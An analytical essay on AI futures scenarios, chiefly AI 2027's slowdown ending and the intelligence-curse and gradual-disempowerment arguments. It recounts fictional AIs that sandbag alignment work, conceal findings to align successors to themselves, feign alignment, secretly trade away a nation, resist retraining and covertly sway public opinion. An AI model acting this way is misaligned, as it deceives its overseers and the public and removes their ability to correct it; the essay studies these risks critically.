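A reader who had made his own estimates thought progress in Laine's story was too slow. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027 or 2028. He thought a robot economy might follow a year or two later and could double in size in a week or less. Laine replied that AI progress doesn't slow down in his story, but that by then a lack of intelligence is holding back almost nothing. If the reader is right, the first project to reach superintelligence could become unbeatable before its rivals caught up. The result might then look more like *AI 2027*, in which a committee of officials and company leaders commands the superintelligence. Whether Laine's world avoids a single ruler therefore depends more on how fast factories can grow than on politics.

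Another reader expected the AI companies to replace the American government, since they would control the robots. Laine thought politicians were "pretty good at recognising a serious threat to their power", and pointed out that there is one government but several competing laboratories. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 supports him, but fits less well with his prediction that the laboratories would come to depend on the government so much that they would follow its hints.

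### Elections, property and consent in 2040

In 2040 presidents, Party leaders and company owners still hold power on paper, but AIs do all the executive work, even those that are officially only advisers. The leaders no longer understand what their AIs are doing, so they are less able to catch a mistake than the president who signs whatever her AI drafts. They see their wealth and power increasing, so they have no reason to call a halt.

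American elections shape some major policies. The 2032 result determines who may sell robot services, and in 2036 public anger about atrocities in Venezuela leads the president to overthrow its government, which by then can be done at the press of a button. But voters never get a say on the robot build-up. The political elite agrees that America must beat China, and treats domestic policy mainly as a way to keep the country stable during that competition.

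Property is worth a great deal to the few who have it. A trillionaire with tens of millions of robots can build a city in a day. Most people without property, or a government job created to give them a salary, depend on the state's generosity, and Laine thinks governments would struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on humans. Even so, if a government's resources had grown a thousandfold, 1% of them would be ten times its entire former budget. Laine expects material comfort for everyone within a few years of 2040, with some luck in who the leaders are.

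In "A History of the Future", drones and surveillance have removed the threat of rebellion in the poorer dictatorships, and some rulers murder their subjects for amusement. China's billion people are safe because the Party promised they would be, but nobody outside the Party could enforce that promise. One reader suggested that governments should make such commitments now, while it is easier to ask for them, perhaps through an amendment to the US Constitution. He thought aligned AIs might uphold the amendment better than the average president would, but that would depend on whether the people who trained them wanted them to.

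### The intelligence curse

In Laine's scenario, some politicians realise by 2027 that once AI powers the economy, the nation loses nothing if its population plummets. Drago and Laine (2025) develop this idea into a general argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago commented on the scenario before it was published, so the scenario and the essays are not independent evidence for each other.

The argument is that AI first does the work of junior staff, so companies stop hiring them, and then takes over more senior jobs until it can replace the executives. As this happens across the economy, more income comes from owning AI and less from human work. Governments then get most of their revenue from AI and lose a strong reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy and content. Citizens can't do much about it, because strikes have no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work.

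Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse. The governments of many oil-rich countries rely on oil revenue and need little from their people, who often end up worse off than people in countries with more varied economies. A state funded by income tax recovers part of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and find jobs, but a state funded by oil or data centres recovers much less, so it needs some other reason to provide the school.

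Companies may struggle to replace staff because of tacit knowledge, which people use at work but never write down. Drago discussed this obstacle in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). In "A History of the Future", some firms dismiss many staff and then discover that one of them knew something essential, but nobody can say who. This probably only delays the replacement of staff. By 2030 in the scenario, OpenAI's best model can work out such knowledge for itself, and the company dismisses almost everyone.

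The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a government that doesn't need people will stop serving them. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work, because pensioners vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. Drago and Laine could answer that a government respects elections partly because it would need soldiers, police and taxpayers to get away with cancelling them, and that enough robots would remove that need. This is a serious answer, but it shows only that rulers could stop serving people, and they might not want to.

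Laine gives the rulers' wishes a lot of weight. When a reader credited a few altruists in the AI companies with preventing the worst outcomes in the story, he replied that the leaders' view of themselves mattered far more. American leaders, he said, think of themselves as freedom-loving and Chinese leaders as civilised, and both want to act accordingly. He compared them to the British elite of the 1700s, which, on one historian's account, turned against slavery largely because it offended their idea of Britons as a free people. If Laine is right, leaders can resist the curse. But the leaders in his story grew up when states still needed their citizens, and their sense of obligation is fading by the late 2030s.

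Drago and Laine don't want to rely on good leaders, and they think reformed institutions would not be stable by themselves. They also want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful, though it is hard to see how that would last if AI became better and cheaper than people at everything. Drago has since co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that works on privacy-preserving AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

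Drago and Laine describe powerful people who stop caring about everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the powerful could lose control as well, without anyone seizing it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
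3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence get weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AIs will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that needs no workers can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and then profit from the new rules.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence events, and they have no way back.

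Culture is the least obvious of the three systems. People have always made it and passed it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AIs could produce and spread ideas without that limit. In Laine's version, fashions change mostly because AIs are reacting to other AIs by the 2030s.

Kulveit and colleagues regard the last step as an existential catastrophe that could end in human extinction. They published a version of the paper at a leading machine-learning conference under the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper as a good statement of something he had been trying to say for a while. He wrote that all the known options for solving the problem "seem horrible".

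*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical. It finds that the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technological progress, even though a slow decline gives people time to intervene. In Laine's story, India, Bangladesh and Brazil try to do so by banning robots and neural networks, but the build-up continues in America and China. The objection would be much stronger if voters in one of the leading countries were likely to do the same, but in Laine's account the fear of falling behind prevents it.

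I think the third step is the most doubtful if AI is aligned.

A LessWrong reader asked Laine why it would matter that people no longer understand the world if they can make AIs that are fully helpful to them. The reader suggested that someone losing influence could ask an AI how it was happening and whom to vote for.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning each AI with its makers' intentions is enough, and the arms race in Laine's story illustrates why. The American and Chinese governments might each prefer a slower build-up of robots, but neither will slow down alone. Each tells its AIs to keep up with the other side. The AIs obey, and the result is a race that neither government wanted. Over many rounds of this, Laine writes, the future comes to depend more on "what propagates fastest" than on what anybody asked for.

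Another reader doubted that competition would be so harsh, since preserving human values might cost almost nothing compared with the wealth of an AI economy. Laine answered that more intelligence would make competition tighter and leave less to spare. But he was unsure of the eventual outcome, and saw plausible arguments for expecting either ruthless competition or "absolute unalterable lock-in".

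In Laine's story, AI diplomats divide the solar system while the weapons are already on their way to Mars. Diplomats that good could presumably negotiate a limit on the robot race too, but Laine doesn't explain why neither government asks them to.

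## AI 2027's slowdown ending: a committee in command of superintelligence

*AI 2027* assumes that AIs will speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months could decide who governs, whereas in Laine's story nobody gets far enough ahead in AI to rule everyone else. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the more hopeful of its two endings, between 10 and 20 American executives and officials, few of them elected, end up in command of an aligned superintelligence.

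### Who wrote it, and how

Eli Lifland, who ranks first on RAND's all-time forecasting leaderboard, recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast how much compute each side would have and how well it could guard its models. Scott Alexander then rewrote several drafts.

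Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. They worked forward from the present one period at a time. They reached an ending, discarded the story and started again many times. Their tabletop exercises made them specify what each side would do.

The AI 2027 team first finished the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. In it, the leading company keeps using an AI that secretly has its own goals, and that AI's successors eventually kill almost everyone. The team then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control.

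In Appendix W, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they endorse the decision to slow down but don't endorse many of the other actions in this ending. They consider its technical assumptions optimistic, and call it their best guess at how the world could muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending, and link to Aschenbrenner's default plan for alignment.

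Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a safer version, in which things would still turn out well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make one work with realistic geopolitics, so the published ending has a short slowdown, the longest they found believable.

### From a leaked memo to a merged industry

In the story, the fictional company OpenBrain leads the field by September 2027. Its newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person and runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. China has stolen an earlier model, and the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

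OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests but doesn't prove that Agent-4 has been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks.

In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that its aims may differ from the country's. Without a vote in Congress, officials expand an existing contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, which will command superintelligence. Several government employees sit on it alongside OpenBrain's leaders. The officials also consider replacing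 the chief executive, but back off when the company's employees protest.

The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the race ending, the same committee hears the same arguments and votes 6–4 to carry on, so whether humanity survives depends on how two people vote. The close vote gives Kokotajlo and colleagues a convenient place for the story to branch, but two people really could decide the outcome in so small a group.

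OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier work. The copies contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand the inside of a neural network, and had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to older models.

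By November this has erased most of OpenBrain's lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. America has about 70% in total, but the rest is in small clusters or otherwise too hard to move.

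The merger goes smoothly because the other companies' leaders cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments for their compute, and they join the merged project with much of their staff. Such cooperation looks doubtful after 2026, when Anthropic took the Pentagon to court over a measure that threatened much less than the closure of its research. But the Pentagon never offered Amodei shared command of superintelligence, which is roughly what the executives in the story get.

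### The four Safer models

OpenBrain now builds models that have to reason in written English, and avoids training them to make that reasoning look good. The first, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals because its training is much like Agent-4's, but people can read its plans, so it can't get far with a plot. The researchers try many training methods, read each resulting model's reasoning, and compare it with what they wanted. Safer-2 is the first model to come out aligned.

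| Model | Date in the story | Ability | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | November 2027 | Speeds up AI research 20 times (Agent-4 managed 70) | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About equal to Agent-4 in October | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Better than top experts at nearly every mental task | Not fully, though Safer-2 can | The evidence is good |
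| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligent | No | Yes, but nobody can be sure |

Each model helps check the next, so from Safer-3 onwards people depend on AIs to tell them whether a newer AI is safe. AIs also write most of the tests for Safer-4 and most of the argument that it can be trusted. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. This is the second stage of Aschenbrenner's plan, the stage that frightened him, compressed into a few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues stipulate that the committee's superintelligence is aligned, but the people in the story can only hope that it is.

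### The committee's rules

If the AIs are going to obey, it matters a great deal whom they obey. OpenBrain's Spec, the document that sets out its models' goals and rules, is vague about the chain of command, which determines whose orders an AI follows when orders conflict. But it seems to put the company's leaders at the top.

A few people in the merged project fantasise about taking over the world, although they wouldn't put it like that even to themselves. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself. The President might think nobody voted for the chief executive, so he should take charge now and work out something better later. So far nobody has tried it, because some have scruples and others fear that an ally or the AI would betray them. The researchers who read the models' reasoning might also spot a hidden loyalty.

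By now the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts four rules:

1. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec.
2. An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any individual leader of the project. A leader's order outranks one from anybody else in the project.
3. The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
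4. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the models, apart from those of ordinary customers.

Suppose the chief executive wants to get rid of the President's allies. If he asks Safer-3 for a plan, the other members' assistants will find the conversation in the logs, perhaps within minutes. If he tells Safer-3 to make its successor loyal to him, it should refuse, because the committee hasn't approved that. To rewrite the Spec, he needs the agreement of the people he is trying to remove. The President faces the same obstacles. Without the rules, he might have used his position as commander-in-chief to claim sole command of the military's AIs.

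These protections are decent against a single plotter but weaker against a faction. AI 2027 doesn't say how many votes it takes to approve an order. If a bare majority is enough, as it was in October, six members could direct the AIs against the other four without changing the Spec. The logs also become less useful as the models improve, because they record what a member asked and what the AI replied, but after Safer-2 people can't fully follow why it replied as it did.

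All four rules protect the committee's members from one another, but they protect no one else. If the members agree, they can put whatever they like in the Spec. The logs would record what they had done, but courts, Congress and journalists can't read them. Voters can replace the President, and a new President could presumably replace the other officials, but nobody outside the project can vote out the executives. The first rule, which stops one member from seizing the AIs, could even make reform harder. If approval by the full committee has to be unanimous, any one member could block a decision to hand the AIs over to Congress.

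Outsiders' best protection is probably that a committee member who objected to the committee's plans could take evidence from the logs to the press. This threat influences the other members during the election, but it works only while at least one member is willing to oppose the rest.

In Appendix R, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards, such as training AIs to follow the law and to stay out of a constitutional crisis if the law is unclear. Other suggestions are to publish the principles AIs use to decide what advice to give, and to share some abilities widely so that no faction has much better AI than everyone else. The committee adopts little of this, apart from letting its members watch each other. That choice is one of the more believable parts of the story, because the members have an obvious reason to protect themselves first.

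### From advice to steering

By February 2028 the chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Its 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed and prepare full reports on the 100 questions an official seems most likely to ask. If he asks something else, they can write a new report 100 times as fast as his best analysts. This would be convenient, but an official given so many finished reports might not think of many questions of his own.

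When the two men ask Safer-3 how to proceed, it gives them three options. America can keep its AIs confined, but China will then gain an overwhelming advantage. It can race hard and then crush China or destroy it from within, at the risk of nuclear war. Or it can make a deal that gives both sides most of what they want and leaves more time to be careful. Two months earlier, diplomats had discussed a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator as separate ideas. All three would presumably fall under Safer-3's third option.

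The President consults his advisers and the committee, and chooses to race. He isn't simply deferring to the AI at this point, since Safer-3's description of the three options makes the deal sound much the best, but he does choose from the AI's list. By June, American diplomats wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them during talks with China, and in practice the AIs on both sides are steering the negotiations. In July the President accepts a treaty that the two AIs have worked out between them.

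In May, the public gets a smaller but still superhuman version of Safer-4 that has been instructed to improve people's opinion of AI. The public doesn't know about these instructions, according to a note to the scenario. Two months earlier, OpenBrain's net approval rating was around −20%, and most voters wanted AI to stop.

The committee's rules don't prevent this kind of abuse, because it harms no member. It also doesn't require a misaligned AI, since Safer-4 is doing what the people in charge of it want. It is worse than an advertising campaign, because people know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, but they would ask Safer-4 for help with their work or their health and take its remarks about AI as honest advice. If Americans later approve of the new order, it will be hard to tell how much of that approval is their own judgement. AI 2027 mentions the instructions only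 in a sentence and a short note.

### The 2028 election

The Vice President runs for President, and in March he campaigns on the administration's record of preventing OpenBrain from creating a dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain creates Safer-4 a month later.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee's members support different candidates. The logs are open, so none of them can get its help in secret. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others reply that the public would also benefit if the other candidates could ask. The committee eventually gives both major parties equal access. Some members agree to this on principle, and others because they fear a colleague would otherwise go to the press.

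Around the same time, the committee asks Safer-3 for help with harder questions. The committee's members wonder whether the Spec could give equal weight to everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. They also ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself. But they mostly try to avoid answering these questions, because they have more urgent things to do.

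By September the Vice President, who was far behind in March, is five points ahead. The administration has released more information, the arms build-up has slowed, and the treaty with China is very popular. When people at public meetings ask him who controls the AIs, he refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4. His opponent says Congress should control them, not an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow. This satisfies most voters, and he wins easily in November.

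His answer is weak, though partly right. A legislature can't approve each move in a cyberwar, but it could set the rules in advance, read the logs afterwards and confirm the committee's members. None of this would have to happen at the speed of an AI. If being slow is enough to disqualify Congress, it will probably be disqualified for ever, because AIs will probably always be faster than politicians.

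Equal access to Safer-4 makes the election fairer, but the President still has an advantage. The opponent can ask Safer-4 how to handle a crisis, but only the President can act on the answer. The President also sits on the committee with several allies, while the opponent has few supporters there. Because the committee could have voted against equal access, the election's fairness depends on its members' goodwill. This gives the winner a weaker claim to rule than if the committee had no power to make the election unfair.

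### Objections to the slowdown ending

Lifland himself raised one of the better objections when he told AXRP that power would be much less concentrated if three companies had similar AIs than if one company led. On this view, the merger of November 2027 is a mistake in at least one respect, because it replaces six competing projects with one. In the story, the merger is justified by OpenBrain's need for compute. OpenBrain has just given up its lead for safety, and half the world's compute lets it recover that lead before DeepCent can take advantage. America thus reduces the risk from a misaligned AI partly by accepting a greater risk from the people in command of an aligned one.

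A different objection is that an aligned AI might have opinions. In one reader's alternative version of the story, some AIs want to help humanity without making people useless, for instance by doing all their work and keeping them entertained. The AIs' owners want exactly that, which brings them into conflict with the AIs. The reader also suggests that the government might keep all the merged companies' AIs running and have them check one another's work. The AIs would then have to agree on their successor's goals. A misaligned AI might settle for a share of the resources, but it is harder to see how AIs with different ideals for human life could divide the Earth.

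An AI can be aligned with one company's wishes and still threaten another company, and putting them all in one project doesn't end the disagreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by closing the other projects and keeping a single line of models. But the committee's members still want different things and can't decide what the Spec should say about them. Lifland's general view is that if AIs are aligned, the most important factor is who controls them and sets their rules, not how many there are. He allows that this could be wrong if the AIs' own values push people in some direction.

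The same reader points out that the slowdown works only if America has compute to spare. If China invaded Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, America might lose the advantage that lets it slow down. China might also lose its chips from Taiwan, so the effect depends on where China gets its supply.

AI Futures Project doesn't defend the ending against most of these criticisms, because *AI 2027* never proposed it as a plan. Lifland said that humanity "barely got by" in it, and that it may still leave power very concentrated. The group's own proposal, *AI 2040*, relies on the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence. The main difference is the time available to make AI safe. OpenBrain has a few months, with a rival close behind, while the governments in *AI 2040* have ten years and an agreement.

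### How the authors' dates have moved

The title made many readers think the whole scenario depended on one year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder, an easier milestone, was 2030. Critics, including the blogger titotal, then found faults in the forecasting model behind these dates. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and the team adjusted the model, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

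A new version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Newspapers took this as a retreat, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Lifland complained that journalists had attributed his figures to Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI had moved only to 2030.

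During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved faster than they expected at long programming tasks. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. It also admitted a political miss, since China starts to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 in the story and they had seen no sign of that.

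The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

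All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean a system that a company would choose if it could have either that system alone or the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but not the conclusion. Faster progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but not that an excellent AI researcher will soon be an excellent diplomat or general, because the data needed to learn those jobs may be hard to collect. In the slowdown ending, the committee has so much power because the AI is skilled at politics. If that skill comes years after research skill, Congress will have more time to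 catch up.

Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), is also more cautious. He gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough for the world to need a plan.

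Lifland and colleagues now call for an urgent pause or at least a substantial slowdown. Ideally, they would like the whole industry to stop and an international agreement to follow. They want this before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher, because they don't think the companies are on track to align one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain already depends on such a researcher when the Oversight Committee first meets.

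## AI 2027's treaty and world government: a settlement made by the AIs

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese leaders hold a summit in June 2028, and each side's superintelligence tells its delegation what to say. The American AI, Safer-4, is aligned. China's DeepCent-2 isn't, but its advice has been so good that the Chinese government has built the AI into the military. Within weeks, the two AIs agree on the future of both countries.

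### The private offer

Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese leaders this, and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then propose tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of the data centres' security, and the talks go no further.

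In July, DeepCent-2 privately admits to Safer-4 that the suspicion is correct, in a way it could later deny, perhaps by hiding euphemisms in its published writing. It doesn't care about China. It wants to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information, and to work on interesting research problems forever. It asks what Safer-4 would give it in exchange for the Chinese population.

The AIs settle this more by game-theoretic calculation than by haggling. America and Safer-4 are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 doesn't mind what happens on Earth, so it will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in exchange for a few more percent of space.

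No Chinese leader would sign that, so the AIs also write a peace treaty for people to read, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "decoy". The treaty gives both countries almost everything they want.

The White House knows about both agreements, because Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately. The Chinese leaders and the public in both countries know only about the decoy, and the public is delighted with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether anyone tells Congress. In a note, they consider whether the White House could warn Beijing and use an AI-built lie detector to show it was telling the truth. They conclude that China wouldn't trust an American device, and that DeepCent-2 might have rigged a Chinese one.

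In November, American voters reward the Vice President for a treaty whose real terms allow America to overthrow the other side. The President knows more than the voters do, but he has to rely on Safer-4's account of what the AIs agreed, because no human can decode DeepCent-2's messages.

### How Consensus-1 works

The two AIs don't trust each other either, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Consensus-1 must put this duty above any later order and resist any attempt to retrain it. (In the race ending, two misaligned AIs build an AI with the same name.) Kokotajlo and colleagues think building an AI to enforce a treaty would be easy once alignment is solved, since an AI that reliably follows a Spec could reliably follow a treaty instead.

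The harder part is making sure both countries really hand over to Consensus-1. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design chips that can run only Consensus-1 and that show damage if anyone tampers with them. America and China convert their chip factories to make these, then replace their old chips at the same pace while monitoring each other. They can start with the most important chips, so that cheating has serious drawbacks early on.

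They don't need to replace every chip. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a country that broke the treaty when the work was 30% complete would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its adversary's. The numbers below extend their example but are invented for illustration. Suppose each country has 100 units of chips, military strength depends only on chips, and America breaks the treaty.

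| Share replaced in each country | Chips that still obey America | Chips that would oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 30 + 100 = 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 + 100 = 150 |
| 70% | 30 | 70 + 100 = 170 |

A supermajority is enough because, once more than half the chips have been replaced, the American government would be outnumbered at home even if China did nothing.

If America started with 300 units and China with 100, America could break the treaty and still expect to win until a third of the chips had been replaced, when the two sides would have 200 units each. A larger American lead would delay that point, but never past the replacement of half the chips. The weaker country therefore bears most of the early risk, although it would be in at least as much danger without a treaty.

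Either country could hide a data centre full of old chips. But the treaty-bound AIs that run most of its infrastructure would have to search for it, and a small hidden project would struggle to keep up with the large monitored ones. The calculation leaves out weapons that don't depend on AI chips, such as a nuclear missile with a human crew.

### An AI that nobody can overrule

Until July 2028, every AI in this ending is formally an adviser or a subordinate. The President could reject the treaty that Safer-4 brings him, and the full Oversight Committee could rewrite Safer-4's Spec. Once the chips are replaced, nobody can give Consensus-1 a different job. Within that one job, it is a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, because it acts on a standing mandate, by force if necessary, without asking permission.

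Governments can usually leave a treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. In AI 2027, two AIs agree the 2028 treaty in a few days. The scenario mentions no way for a government to leave it, or for both governments to amend it, so a president elected in 2040 would still be bound by its terms.

Enforcing the treaty is also a broader job than it sounds, because Consensus-1 would presumably have to decide what counts as a violation. AI 2027 first says that the new chips can run only Consensus-1, and later that they can run any AI that complies with the treaty. The later version is probably the intended one, since Safer-4's successors are still at work in 2029. If so, Consensus-1 decides which AIs may run at all, in an economy where AIs do nearly everything.

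Consensus-1 secretly enforces the AIs' private agreement instead of the treaty that China signed. Chinese leaders think they have installed a safeguard against American aggression, but its instructions allow America to overthrow them.

### The world in 2029 and 2030

By 2029, a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, even in developing countries, and many diseases have cures. Some people have made-up government jobs and others live on the basic income. Nearly all of the government's revenue will soon come from taxing or owning the AI companies. Even trillionaires rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

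The government mostly lets people find their own way through all this. Most get their main help from a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which does its best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say what the topics are or who chooses them. They list some questions that people still have to decide together, including who should own the resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and what the government may keep secret indefinitely. Voters would need honest advice most on these questions. But in 2028 the AIs had already settled part of the question of who owns space resources, in an agreement that the government was keeping secret.

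A superintelligent surveillance system watches everyone, though it mostly limits itself to real crime. The latest version of Safer is so good at public relations that there is little dissent. Some people suggest asking Safer how humanity should live from now on. Others object that it could talk people into anything, so it would in effect be choosing for them.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. A bloodless coup follows, carried out with the help of drones, which the AIs on both sides of the Pacific have been planning for years. China then holds elections. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a highly federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

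Many people in China might prefer this to one-party rule. But foreigners and their AIs planned the revolution, and AIs that could arrange a bloodless coup could presumably also arrange the protests that led to it. Chinese voters can now choose their own government, but they join a federation in which America has the final say.

### Would China accept the chips?

In June, the Chinese leaders won't let Americans look at DeepCent-2's weights, but in July they agree to put chips that an American AI helped to design into their army's command systems. This makes sense only because they trust DeepCent-2, which recommends it. If it had advised them honestly, they would surely have refused. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept even an agreement to slow AI down if it leaves China permanently in second place, and the private agreement leaves China much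 worse off than second place.

Two governments with honest advisers might still want a fair version of the treaty, and they would have to decide whether the chips were safe. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, Thane Ruthenis thought people could never safely rely on a superintelligence's own tools to check whether it was keeping a bargain. Even if it gave them a mathematical proof, it might be exploiting a bug in the proof checker or a mistake that people predictably make about what the proof means. If he is right, inspectors from both countries could examine a Consensus-1 chip for years and still not know whether it was safe.

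Researchers are trying to reduce how much rivals have to trust each other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of putting a monitor in every chip. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, who are Chinese and Western researchers, discussed in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the United States and China might develop verification tools that both trust. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, is a precedent, and Amodo's *AI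 Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites it as an inspiration.

These methods still fall well short of what Consensus-1 would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, though they are laborious and can't be continuous. It also quotes an assessment that the strictest kind of audit, which includes destroying sample chips to test them and watching constantly for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of weapons and other mobile devices that use AI, a category that includes the scenario's robot armies of 2028.

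*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the current methods it covers can detect a violation but can't enforce compliance by themselves. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related criticism of AI Futures Project's later plan, arguing that monitoring may show that a country has broken an agreement but doesn't give either country a reason to stay in one as their relative power changes. Consensus-1 solves that problem because a government that changes its mind can no longer withdraw. But that gives a government a strong reason to refuse Consensus-1, unless it fears its rival's AI more than losing control of its own army.

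Real diplomacy has so far moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), though neither side explained how this would work. An AI that could start a civil war to defend a treaty would seem to break that agreement. Real talks are also much slower than in *AI 2027*, where governments go from the private offer to an agreed treaty within a month. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty. It also observes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced AI.

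AI Futures Project has moved away from Consensus-1. In *AI 2040*, America and China make a deal in 2029 and deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware. The threat works much like nuclear deterrence, and people decide whether to carry it out.

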